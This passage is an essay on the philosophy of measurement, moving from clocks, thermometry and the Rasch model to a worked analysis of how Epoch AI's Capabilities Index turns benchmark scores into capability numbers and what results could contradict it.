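The radar result also depends on the assumptions that the transmitter's frequency is steady, that the speed of light is the same in both directions, and that each second on the station's clock is as long as the next. The last assumption is hard to check because nobody can put two seconds side by side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Poincaré thought that no fact of nature requires scientists to call two durations equal, and that they do so because it simplifies their descriptions. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar point about length. If some force stretched every object equally when it was moved, no ruler could detect the change, so he took "a measuring rod keeps its length when transported" to be a rule for using the word "length".

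To test F = ma, however, radar only has to avoid assuming that law. Elucidations' *measurement epistemology* notes, for instance, that satellite navigation depends on corrections for how speed and gravity affect the satellites' clocks. These corrections come from relativity, and an error in them would not automatically make a radar measurement agree with a spring.

Some clocks would be a worse choice because they assume Newton's laws. From 1960 to 1967 the official second was defined as a fraction of the year 1900, and astronomers determined the time by comparing the observed positions of the Moon and planets with tables calculated from Newtonian mechanics. Anyone who used that time to check whether the planets obey Newton's laws would have been partly checking the tables against themselves. The second is now defined by the radiation of caesium atoms, which removes this particular circularity.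 It is therefore more useful to ask whether a clock assumes the law under test than whether it is free of theory.

### Where the account breaks down

E1 to E3 hold only in small laboratories. In a falling laboratory, a body nearer the Earth falls slightly faster than one higher up, so balances at different heights can't all read exactly zero. The leftover gravity is of the order of gd/R, where d is the size of the laboratory and R its distance from the Earth's centre. Stefanini and Reali put it at about 10⁻⁵ g for a laboratory 10 metres across, but this looks like a unit error, because their formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ g. With either figure, a laboratory counts as inertial only to the extent that its balances are too coarse to detect the leftover gravity.

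The laboratory must also not rotate, and a single balance can't detect rotation about its own position. Kokarev retells Poincaré's story of a spinning planet under permanent cloud, whose physicists have never seen the stars. They find a force that pushes bodies away from two points on the surface. The force is proportional to mass and follows a simple formula with a constant, α, which they take for a constant of nature. Eventually someone suggests that the planet is turning and that α is the square of its rate of rotation. On Earth, the same effect makes bodies at the equator about 0.3% lighter. The physicists' measurements were all correct, but without a gyroscope to detect the rotation, they mistook a fact about their laboratory for a law.

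The most important condition is that all materials fall with the same acceleration. Otherwise the ratio of two bodies' weights would change from one laboratory to another, E1 would be false, and no laboratory could have zero gravity for every material at once. The best test comes from MICROSCOPE, a French satellite that carried test masses of titanium and platinum alloys. *MICROSCOPE mission* (2022) gives the relative difference between their accelerations as −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a statistical uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a systematic uncertainty of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is consistent with no difference.

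Electrodes in the satellite held each mass in the centre of its cage, and scientists calculated the difference in acceleration from the voltages this took, as *Precision Gravity Tests and the Einstein Equivalence Principle* (2020) explains. The best evidence for a condition of the second law therefore comes from an instrument that converts forces into accelerations. This does limited harm, because a conversion factor that was wrong by the same amount for both masses would change the size of a real difference but couldn't create a false one. Factors that were wrong by different amounts could, so the mission spent about 300 orbits on calibration. It also carried a second pair of masses, both made of platinum, which should have shown no difference under any law of gravity.

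### Chang's problem

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, showed in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) that the difficulty with the accelerometer is general. He called it the *problem of nomic measurement*, where "nomic" means "to do with laws". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, sets out the problem in steps. We want to know a quantity X that we can't observe, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y). But to discover or test f, we need values of both X and Y, and we can't get values of X without f.

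An accelerometer measures acceleration by the stretch of a spring. The assumed relation between the two is easy to check because radar can also measure acceleration. Early researchers on heat had no such independent way to measure temperature, and their thermometers disagreed between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer showed 50 degrees, an alcohol one showed 44 and a water one 26.

Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to find the true temperature by mixing water. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, equal amounts of water at 0 and 80 degrees should give water at 40. That mixture read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on one filled with water. De Luc concluded that nature had meant mercury for thermometers. But he had assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which was as doubtful as the assumption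 he was testing. The chemist John Dalton objected in 1808 that such mixtures were of little use until someone had settled whether water warms this way. Dalton's own theory made the mixtures warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's made them cooler.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, since a type can't be giving true temperatures if two examples of it disagree. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass showed 354. Air thermometers did much better, and two that held air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340.

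Regnault's test is a good way to eliminate instruments, but those that pass may still be wrong. If the force needed to accelerate a mass grew with the square of the acceleration, accelerometers designed on the assumption that F = ma would still agree perfectly, whatever their masses and springs. In a car accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, they would all show 9. Only something like radar, which tracks the car's motion without assuming F = ma, would expose the mistake.

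Agreement between different kinds of instrument is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns a difference in temperature into an electric current, and got −40.5 degrees. According to NYU, six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of this. Pouillet had good reason to believe that his instruments were responding to the same thing, but the modern value is −38.8, so all of them read more than a degree too low.

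Chang calls his answer to the problem *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start with the standards they have, use them to build better ones, and then use the better ones to correct the first. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that nobody in this history found a starting point beyond doubt. Regnault had just shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable, but he still used them inside his air thermometer to correct for the air in its connecting tubes. There was so little of this air that an error of a few degrees hardly mattered. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute temperature scale based on the theory of heat engines, revised it after James Joule's work on energy, and then worked with Joule to connect it to real gas thermometers.

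I find this convincing as an account of how thermometry improved, but it requires an independent source of corrections. Thermometry had gases, metals, electric currents and heat engines to draw on, and any of them might have disagreed with the rest. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, argues that circular measurement is a threat where there is no independent way to assess the procedure, and examines Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century attempt to measure sensation as a case. Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed fraction of what they start with. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102, say, will need 204 to notice a change from 200. Fechner treated each such step as an equal increase in sensation. That may be right, but checking it would require another way to measure sensation,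 and it was far from clear what that could be.

### When two routes make a test

The difference between the accelerometer and Fechner's scale gives a test for other equations. Observations can refute an inference from one quantity to another when investigators can also measure each quantity without assuming the link between them. For F = ma, they can measure force with a spring and acceleration with radar, then check whether the results fit the equation. An accelerometer alone can't provide this check because both values are calculated from the stretch of the same spring.

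A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. The physicist Allan Franklin and his colleagues argued in 1989 that it can still be used to test whether bodies expand when heated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, their reason was that the experimenter can first check it against a thermometer that keeps a gas at constant volume and measures its pressure. Nothing in the gas thermometer has to expand, so its readings could show that the mercury thermometer is wrong.

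The second route must also be calibrated independently of the first. If a maker marks every degree on an alcohol thermometer by copying a mercury thermometer beside it, the two will agree at those marks, so their agreement is no evidence about either liquid. This is easy to overlook because the finished instruments look independent.

A disagreement between two routes doesn't show which one is at fault. When De Luc's mixtures and his alcohol thermometer differed, the error could have come from the alcohol or from his assumption about heat. A third route helps, especially if it shares few assumptions with the other two. But without a second route, no disagreement can appear at all. For AI benchmarks, one candidate for a second route is the time skilled people need for a task, which someone can record before any AI system has attempted it.

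## How a table of test results becomes a capability score, and what could contradict it

Epoch calculates its index from benchmark scores alone, and no independent instrument exists to check the result, as a laser does when a calibration laboratory tests an accelerometer. But each benchmark that a model takes gives a separate estimate of its capability, and these estimates can disagree. Regnault used a similar check when he required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other. How strict this check is depends on how many disagreements are possible, which we can count once we have the equation.

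### The Rasch model and the ECI equation

In 1951 Georg Rasch had much the same problem that Epoch has now. He recalled in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977) that the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had progressed during their school years. The pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so ten errors on one text didn't mean the same as ten errors on the next. To compare the texts, Rasch had about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of them.

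For questions with only right and wrong answers, he proposed the equation now known as the *Rasch model*. It is the simplest *item response model*, a type of statistical model in which the chance of success depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In the letters that Epoch uses,

p = σ(C − D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability of a right answer, C is the person's ability and D is the question's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

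The equation is easier to use when written in terms of odds. A 73% chance of success means odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Statisticians call this logarithm the *log-odds*, and in the Rasch model it equals C − D.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the ECI as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here m is an AI model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the score is the share of tasks the model should solve on average. The new term, α_b (alpha), is the benchmark's *slope*, which sets how sharply the expected score rises with capability. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI.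 A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

Specialists in testing disagree about whether to allow such extras. Von Davier writes in *Rasch Model* that admirers of the Rasch model consider its few assumptions an elegant foundation, while critics who prefer more adjustable numbers find them restrictive. A small table illustrates both views.

### Solving a table by hand

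Suppose three models have taken three benchmarks, with these results:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Model 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

In log-odds, the rows are 0, −1, −2; 1, 0, −1; and 2, 1, 0. If the Rasch model is right, each number is a capability minus a difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the differences unchanged, so the table doesn't determine where the scale's zero is. We have to choose it, and the simplest choice is to give Benchmark X a difficulty of 0.

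The first column then gives the three models capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the first row gives the benchmarks difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. That uses five scores and leaves us no choices, so we can predict the other four. Model 2 should score 50% on Y and 27% on Z, and Model 3 should score 73% on Y and 50% on Z. The actual scores match all four predictions.

With slopes, we also have to choose a unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves every predicted score the same. Epoch AI originally fixed both the starting point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1 during the calculation, then converts the results to its published scale.

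Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer has to find the numbers that come closest. Epoch's original program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, which predicts a score of 50% everywhere. It then squared the difference between each prediction and the actual score, added up the squares, and adjusted all the numbers to make the total smaller. The program raised the capability of a model that scored higher than predicted, and the difficulty of a benchmark on which most models scored lower than predicted. Each adjustment changed other predictions, so the program repeated the process until it could find no further improvement. This process, called *joint estimation*, took a few seconds. The current program uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each number.

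### When no numbers fit

If Model 3 had scored 27% instead of 50% on Benchmark Z, the last score in the table, it would still beat Model 2 by one unit of log-odds on both X and Y, but the two models would tie on Z. Their capabilities can't be one unit apart and also equal, so the Rasch model would fail.

No assignment of capabilities, difficulties and slopes gives this table. A slope stretches or shrinks all the gaps on a benchmark by the same factor, so it can't close the gap between Models 2 and 3 on Z while leaving a full unit between Models 1 and 2.

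Suppose instead that the scores on Z are 12%, 18% and 27%. The log-odds are then −2, −1.5 and −1, so the gaps between the models are half as large as on the other two benchmarks. This also contradicts the Rasch model. But the ECI equation fits all three scores if we give Z a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 4. For Model 2, for example, 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5. Epoch would therefore take these scores as showing that Z has a lower slope than the other two benchmarks.

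The difference comes from how many numbers each equation lets us adjust. Call the number of observations minus the number of freely adjustable values the *surplus constraints*. A full table of N models and K benchmarks has NK scores. The Rasch model has N capabilities and K difficulties, one of which we fix by choice, so the surplus is

NK − (N + K − 1) = (N − 1)(K − 1).

The ECI equation adds K slopes and one more choice:

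NK − (N + 2K − 2) = (N − 2)(K − 1).

A table of three models and three benchmarks gives four constraints for Rasch and two for the ECI. With ten of each, there are 81 and 72, so the ECI's slopes remove a much smaller share of the constraints in a large table.

With only two models, the ECI equation can fit any results in which the same model wins on every benchmark. Suppose Model 2 beats Model 1 by 1 unit of log-odds on benchmark X, by 0.2 on Y and by 5 on Z. We can give the models capabilities of 0 and 1 and the benchmarks slopes of 1, 0.2 and 5, and then choose the difficulties to match. Different margins would only require different slopes. The results could contradict the equation only if Model 1 won on one benchmark and lost on another, because one of the slopes would then have to be negative, which Epoch's current version doesn't allow. For two models, then, "more capable" means little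 more than "did better on every test", and the size of the gap is a matter of definition.

A third model changes this. Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ for the three models' log-odds on some benchmark. The difficulty cancels when we subtract one from another, and the slope cancels when we divide:

(ℓ₃ − ℓ₂)/(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) = (C₃ − C₂)/(C₂ − C₁).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the benchmark, so the ratio on the left must be the same for every benchmark. In the original table it is always 1. It is still 1 on Z if the scores are 12%, 18% and 27%, but it drops to 0 if they are 12%, 27% and 27%.

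### Springs and carts

The same reasoning applies to Newton's second law because its equation has the same form as the Rasch model's. In the Rasch model, the odds of success equal e^C, a number for the person, divided by e^D, a number for the question, just as acceleration equals force divided by mass.

Suppose two springs, each always stretched to its own fixed mark, pull two carts. The first spring accelerates the first cart at 2 metres per second squared and the second cart at 1. The second spring accelerates the first cart at 4. If a = F/m holds, with a fixed force for each spring and a fixed mass for each cart, the second spring must accelerate the second cart at 2. We could say that the springs pull with 2 and 4 newtons and the carts have masses of 1 and 2 kilograms, or double all four numbers. But if the fourth acceleration were 3, no forces and masses would fit. The Thread School's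 experiment had this form, which is also a two-by-two table with (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1 surplus constraint.

Rasch drew the comparison himself in his 1960 book, *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests*, where he modelled his approach on James Clerk Maxwell's analysis of mass, force and acceleration. He referred readers back to that discussion in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961). He returned to it in his retirement lecture of March 1972, which appears in English alongside Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Introduction to Georg Rasch's 1972 Retirement Lecture* (2010).

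He told his audience that the volumes written about mass and force seemed to conclude that anyone who knew what one was could say what the other was. He proposed to start without knowing either. An experimenter would use each of several instruments to push each of several bodies and record the accelerations in a table. Physicists had assured him that the rows would be proportional to one another, though they would never bother to do the experiment because they already knew the result. Each acceleration would then be the product of a number for the body and a number for the instrument, and neither number would need a separate definition.

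Rasch added two more thought experiments before he was willing to call these numbers mass and force. Two instruments acting in quick succession should have the effect of one instrument with their combined force, and two bodies tied together should behave like one body with their combined mass. Test results have no comparable property, since nobody expects two AI models working together to have the sum of their capabilities. Rasch thought that his kind of comparison was possible without this additivity, and the springs-and-carts table supports him, but the parallel with mass is incomplete without it.

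He was also clear that such a law has limits, which people find by trying it on new cases. If you kick a kilogram of butter at 20 degrees, he observed, it will stick to your shoe. A magnetic instrument will act quite differently on iron and stone. Observations suggest the law as a hypothesis, which people then test as widely as they can. His view is closer to Feynman's than to Kirchhoff's.

### A check with no unknowns in it

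Rasch had a stronger reply to anyone who suspected circular reasoning. In the 1961 paper, he proved that his model can be checked without knowing, or even estimating, any of the abilities or difficulties.

An example with two students and two questions shows how the proof works. A strong and a weak student each answer an easy and a hard question. Each student gets one right, and each question gets one right answer. Either the strong student solved the hard question and the weak student the easy one, or the reverse. Most people would think the first more likely.

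Let the students' abilities be s and w and the questions' easiness be x and y, so the strong student's odds on the easy question are sx. The chance of success is then sx/(1 + sx) and the chance of failure is 1/(1 + sx). In either case, the probability of the whole outcome is a product of four such fractions with the same four denominators. The numerators multiply to sy × wx in the first case and sx × wy in the second. These products are equal, so the two cases are equally likely, however strong or weak the students are. If we collected many such pairs and found a split of 80 to 20, the Rasch model would be wrong.

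Rasch proved that, for tables of any size, once we know how many questions each person got right and how many people got each question right, every table with those totals is equally likely. He applied a similar test to the children's reading errors. He grouped the children by their total number of errors and checked whether the average number on each text rose in proportion to that total. He wrote that his data passed the test "beautifully".

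Rasch did not see at first how important this was. In 1959 he explained his reading model to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who listened only politely until the number for the person dropped out of the formula. Frisch then kept saying how interesting that was. Some days later, Rasch realised that he ought to find out which models had this property.

The ECI equation lacks this property. Suppose the hard question has a slope of 1 and the easy question a slope of 0.5, and the students' abilities are two units apart. The strong student is then 2.7 times as likely to have solved the hard question as the easy one. We would have to know the slopes and the abilities to know what split to expect. Epoch AI also can't run this check on its current data because it works with average scores. It explains that results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. The ratio of gaps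 between three models still contains no unknowns, but it requires scores accurate enough to divide one gap by another.

### Is difficulty just whatever models fail at?

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that AI evaluation is also circular when researchers infer difficulty entirely from performance: "difficulty is whatever items the system fails on, and ability is whatever predicts success." In their view, a high difficulty then shows only that many systems failed the task.

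This is a fair description of where the numbers come from. But if the definitions were circular in the way Kirchhoff's critics feared, every table would fit them, and the table with 27% in its last cell doesn't. Capability and difficulty are like the unknowns in simultaneous equations, which may have no solution when there are more equations than unknowns.

Voudouris and colleagues also say that two tasks with the same difficulty may require entirely different skills. Some of these cases would show up in the table. If some models were good at arithmetic and others at translation, an arithmetic task and a translation task would rank them differently, and no single set of capability scores would fit both tasks.

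This protection fails when the skills happen to go together. Suppose every model tested so far has improved at arithmetic and translation in step, because its developers used more of everything. A single score fits the table well, and capability looks like one quantity until someone builds a model that can translate but can't add. Poincaré's astronomers were in the same position until a passing star disturbed their planets' orbits. AI capability scores face this risk because, as Voudouris and colleagues note, the systems in such analyses are few and highly correlated.

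Surplus constraints also can't show what makes a task hard. Nobody can work out how to write another task with a difficulty of 4 from that number alone. Voudouris and colleagues therefore criticize item response models only where no theory predicts difficulty in advance. They accept these models in research on memory, for example, where psychologists expect people to find a list harder to recall if the same items also appear as distractions in a different order. They propose treating capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, and requiring evaluators to measure a task's demands before any system attempts it.

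### Does a score depend on who else took the test?

Their second objection is that capability scores shift when researchers add stronger systems to the analysis or remove weaker ones. They say a system's capability can't depend on which other systems researchers tested.

We can test this by deleting Model 1 from the original table. The average score on Benchmark Y rises from 50% to about 62%, so Y would become easier if we defined difficulty as the share of failures. But in log-odds, Y is still one unit harder than X, and Model 3 is still one unit more capable than Model 2.

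Rasch called a comparison of two people *specifically objective* if the result does not depend on which questions we use or who else took the test. Without this property, he wrote, comparing people would be like comparing the volumes of a glass and a bottle and getting a result that depended on the heights of books on a shelf. "Specifically" limits the claim to a stated range of people and questions, just as the law of acceleration holds for solid bodies but not for butter.

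In the lecture he proved which equations allow such comparisons. Suppose an object with the number o meets an agent with the number a, and the result is r(o, a). In mechanics, the object could be a cart and the agent a spring. To compare two objects objectively, we need some function u of their two results that is the same for every agent:

u(r(o₁, a), r(o₂, a)) = v(o₁, o₂).

The right-hand side doesn't contain a, so changing the agent slightly must leave the left-hand side unchanged. Rasch differentiated the equation and found that, for smooth functions, this is possible only if we can rescale the three numbers so that one is the sum of the other two, f(r) = g(o) + h(a). The Rasch model meets this condition because its log-odds are C − D. Newton's law meets it too, because the logarithm of acceleration is the logarithm of force minus the logarithm of mass.

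The ECI equation gives each benchmark two numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, and only part of the property holds. The gap between two models depends on the benchmark, so models with ECIs of 140 and 150 should be 0.8 units of log-odds apart on WeirdML and 2.1 apart on ARC-AGI. But for any three models, the ratio of the gaps between them is still the same on every benchmark.

The ECI is itself such a ratio. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, a score of 174 means that Claude Fable 5.2 is (174 − 130)/(150 − 130) = 2.2 times as far above Sonnet as GPT-5 is. On any benchmark, this ratio and the other two models' scores give a prediction for Fable 5.2. If Sonnet scores 20% and GPT-5 scores 50%, their log-odds are −1.39 and 0, so Fable 5.2 should be at −1.39 + 2.2 × 1.39 = 1.66, which is a score of 84%. If the scores obeyed the equation exactly and the three models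 had taken some of the same benchmarks, Epoch could delete every other model from its table without changing the 174.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that, in practice, the scores change when results for other models are added. Some of this change is harmless, since more data give better estimates of the benchmarks. But in the altered table, where Models 2 and 3 are one unit apart on two benchmarks and equal on the third, any single figure for the gap between them is a compromise that depends on which benchmarks we include. The second charge is therefore right to the extent that the data don't fit the equation, and it can also be right when there are too few data to show whether they fit.

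### Gaps in the table

Epoch's table is mostly empty. The 2025 version had 1,324 test results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table. There were 179 + 2 × 38 − 2 = 253 free values, which left 1,071 surplus constraints, compared with 6,549 for a full table. Those 1,071 constraints still give the results many ways to contradict the capability scores, but they may not be in the parts of the table where we need them.

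Suppose two models, A and B, have never taken the same test. A scored 50% on a mathematics benchmark, and B scored 50% on a coding benchmark. To connect the benchmarks, we need a third model that took both. If it scored 50% on each, and all slopes are 1, the benchmarks are equally hard and A and B are equally capable. But if the only model that took both was a coding specialist that scored 27% in mathematics and 50% in coding, the mathematics benchmark counts as one unit harder, and A comes out one unit more capable than B.

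A and B haven't changed, so here their comparison does depend on which other models took the test. The table can't reveal this problem, because it has four scores and the Rasch model has 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 free values, so any result would fit. If the table had included both linking models, their scores would have contradicted each other. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index works out the relative difficulty of its 41 benchmarks from models that have taken more than one of them, so its comparisons are only as reliable as these overlaps.

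To avoid scoring models on too little data, Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. If other models have already determined the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, four scores give three constraints on the new model. Scores near 0% or 100% are much less informative, because the curve is almost flat there and very different capabilities give nearly the same result. Epoch suspects it overestimated the difficulty of its newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models had yet done well on them.

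The number of surplus constraints can also overstate how well a table tests the equation. Splitting one benchmark at random into two halves would give each model an extra score and increase the number of surplus constraints. But the two halves are unlikely to disagree, even if the equation is wrong. Epoch acknowledges a related problem, which is that such a split would give the benchmark double weight in the fit.

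Then there is *regularisation*, a penalty on large values that many statistical programs add to keep their answers stable. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty from the earlier version of the index as

0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (the sum of all the squared capabilities, difficulties and slopes),

where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks the multiplier is about 0.0004, so where there are plenty of data the penalty hardly matters. It matters when the data leave something open. A model that solved every task would have no best-fitting capability, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinity. The penalty would give it a finite one. Similarly, if two groups of models had no benchmark in common, even indirectly, the penalty would place both groups near zero and so produce a comparison between them that owed nothing to any test.

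Adding a penalty can't hide a contradiction, though, because the program without one already finds the smallest possible total of squared errors. The penalty can only leave that total unchanged or increase it.

The noise levels in the current version are more of a worry. For each benchmark, the Bayesian program estimates how far scores typically scatter around their expected values. If it estimates the scatter at 20 percentage points, a model that was expected to score 50% but scores 27% is only slightly more than one standard deviation off. A benchmark that doesn't fit the equation may then look merely noisy in the results.

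### Dividing the ECI equation

Ramsey and Carnap's method can now separate what the ECI equation claims from what it names. The factual part is

R is the claim that each model can be assigned a number x, and each benchmark numbers y and z, with z positive, so that every expected score equals σ(z(x − y)).

The naming part is

C: if there are such numbers, then the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are such numbers.

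With F = ma alone, R was true however bodies moved, because the force could take a new value at every moment. The ECI equation is more like F = ma combined with the assumption that each cart keeps the same mass and each spring the same pull. Test results can contradict it because each model m has a single capability, C_m, which must be the same on every benchmark. If Epoch allowed each model a separate capability on each benchmark, the equation would fit any table, and R would be true whatever the results were.

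As it stands, R restricts the sizes of the gaps between models once there are at least three models and two benchmarks. With two models, it requires only that one beat the other on every benchmark or that they tie on every benchmark. With a single benchmark, it requires nothing. In all of these cases, neither C nor the choice of 130 and 150 for the two reference models can be false. Because of that choice, the FAQ can call the scale arbitrary without undermining the 84% prediction.

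A remaining difficulty is that the program gives an answer even when R is false. If we fit the Rasch model to the log-odds of the altered table by least squares, Models 1 and 2 come out one unit apart and Models 2 and 3 two-thirds of a unit apart. Although these capabilities look plausible, all nine of the scores they predict are wrong. For example, they predict 36% where Model 3 scored 27%, and 53% where Model 1 scored 50%.

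If such misses are larger than chance would explain, one evaluator can conclude that there is no single capability of the kind that R describes. Another can define capability as the best-fitting number, however badly it fits. That definition works for every possible table, so no result could count against it. Because both evaluators would publish the same 174, readers have to look at the errors left over from the fit to learn which evaluator the data support.

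## What the equation fixes by choice: zero, unit and spacing

Even where the equation fits well, part of what the score of 174 seems to mean comes from Epoch's choices about where the scale starts, how large a point is and how the points are spaced.

The choices of zero and unit do no harm. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on Epoch AI's scale and now scores 150. Epoch AI put the yearly gain of the best models at about 0.6 units on the early scale. The gain is now 14 points a year, but nobody thinks progress has sped up twentyfold.

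Comparisons between gaps stay the same under such a change. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half the step from 100 to 120, and it is still half in Fahrenheit. Ratios of the scores themselves do change. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 34% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but if Epoch added 100 to every score, it would be 19% higher.

Spacing is harder to justify than the zero or the unit. If the step from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as the step from 160 to 170, the scale can show whether progress is speeding up. If not, it can only rank the models. Lewis argues that no one has justified the spacing of any current scale for AI capability.

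### Where the spacing comes from

Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark. To turn these scores into capabilities, we need a *link function*, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch uses the logistic curve, σ, which puts the three models at equal distances. Another curve that statisticians use, the *complementary log-log*, is

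p = 1 − e^(−eˣ),

where x is the gap. It suits a system that gets many independent chances at a task and needs only one of them to come off. It leaves 0% slowly and reaches 100% quickly. Here is what it and two other curves make of the same scores:

| Link function | Gap from 50% to 73% | Gap from 73% to 88% | Second gap ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal (bell-curve) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
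| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Only the last column matters, because the unit can be chosen freely. The second improvement is either as large as the first or three-quarters as large, depending on the choice of curve, and the three scores provide no basis for that choice.

To explain its choice of curve, Epoch AI starts from the simplest assumption, that scores rise in a straight line with capability. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line has to flatten at both ends. That is a good reason to use a curve that flattens, but it doesn't determine which one, because all four curves in the table flatten.

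Data from more benchmarks narrow the choice of curve somewhat. The logistic curve fits the previous section's table of three models and three benchmarks exactly, while the complementary log-log curve fits it only approximately. But if each benchmark may have its own slope, the complementary log-log curve reproduces all nine scores to within one percentage point, and it makes the gap between Models 2 and 3 only about four-fifths of the gap between Models 1 and 2. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score of 73% by about four points, so real results would rarely distinguish the two curves.

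Epoch's data didn't clearly favour the logistic curve or the straight line either. In a comparison that Lewis cites, the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%. More data can show which curve fits better. Chess organisers replaced the normal curve with the logistic one in their ratings because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted.

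Lewis considers the choice among common curves a fairly minor problem. When he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, the ranks correlated with the original scores at about 0.97, and the chart of progress looked much the same. He adds that one would expect this of any scores whose distribution isn't very odd.

### Numbers that no result could tell apart

Evidence can bear on the choice of curve, but not on a second choice in Rasch's model, the spacing of the scale. The odds of success are e^C divided by e^D, so we could just as well use a ratio version, with c = e^C as the capability and d = e^D as the difficulty. Models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the original scale then have capabilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. On a benchmark with d = 1, their odds of success are 1, 2.7 and 7.4 to 1, which gives the same 50%, 73% and 88% as before. The two versions always make the same predictions,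 but the second improvement equals the first on the original scale and is 2.7 times as large on the ratio scale.

Physicists could also choose a different spacing for mass, but they settle it by requiring that masses add when objects are combined. Suppose someone squared every mass and every force, and wrote the second law as a = √(F/m). Carts of 1 and 2 kilograms would now count as 1 and 4, and every acceleration would still come out right. But the two carts tied together would count as 9, not 5, so the new scale would lose the additivity that Rasch wanted before he called his numbers masses. Capability scores don't add in this way, so their spacing remains a choice.

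The ratio version does have a natural zero, the capability of a model that always fails, so we could say that a model with twice the odds of success is twice as capable. In the Rasch model, the odds would double on every question, but in the ECI the increase would vary by benchmark because the benchmarks' slopes differ.

Lewis also objects that even a perfect set of odds would measure how well a model answers questions, which might overstate some improvements in its ability at mathematics or programming and understate others. The best chess engines now never lose to a human, so their odds of winning are practically infinite. But few people would call them infinitely better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

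Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. It says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. It allows that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. If "linear" refers to log-odds, the claim is true by construction, because 10 points always add the same amount to the log-odds on any given benchmark. The claim can be false if it refers to how impressed people are, and Epoch's early analysis gives some reason to doubt it. That analysis made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had found it smaller. Epoch suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the jump feel smaller, or that sparse data had distorted the older scores, and either may be right. Lewis attributes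 the mismatch to the method, which doesn't tie its intervals to anyone's sense of progress.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute has practical consequences for Epoch AI's claim that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI also advised caution with scores from before 2023.

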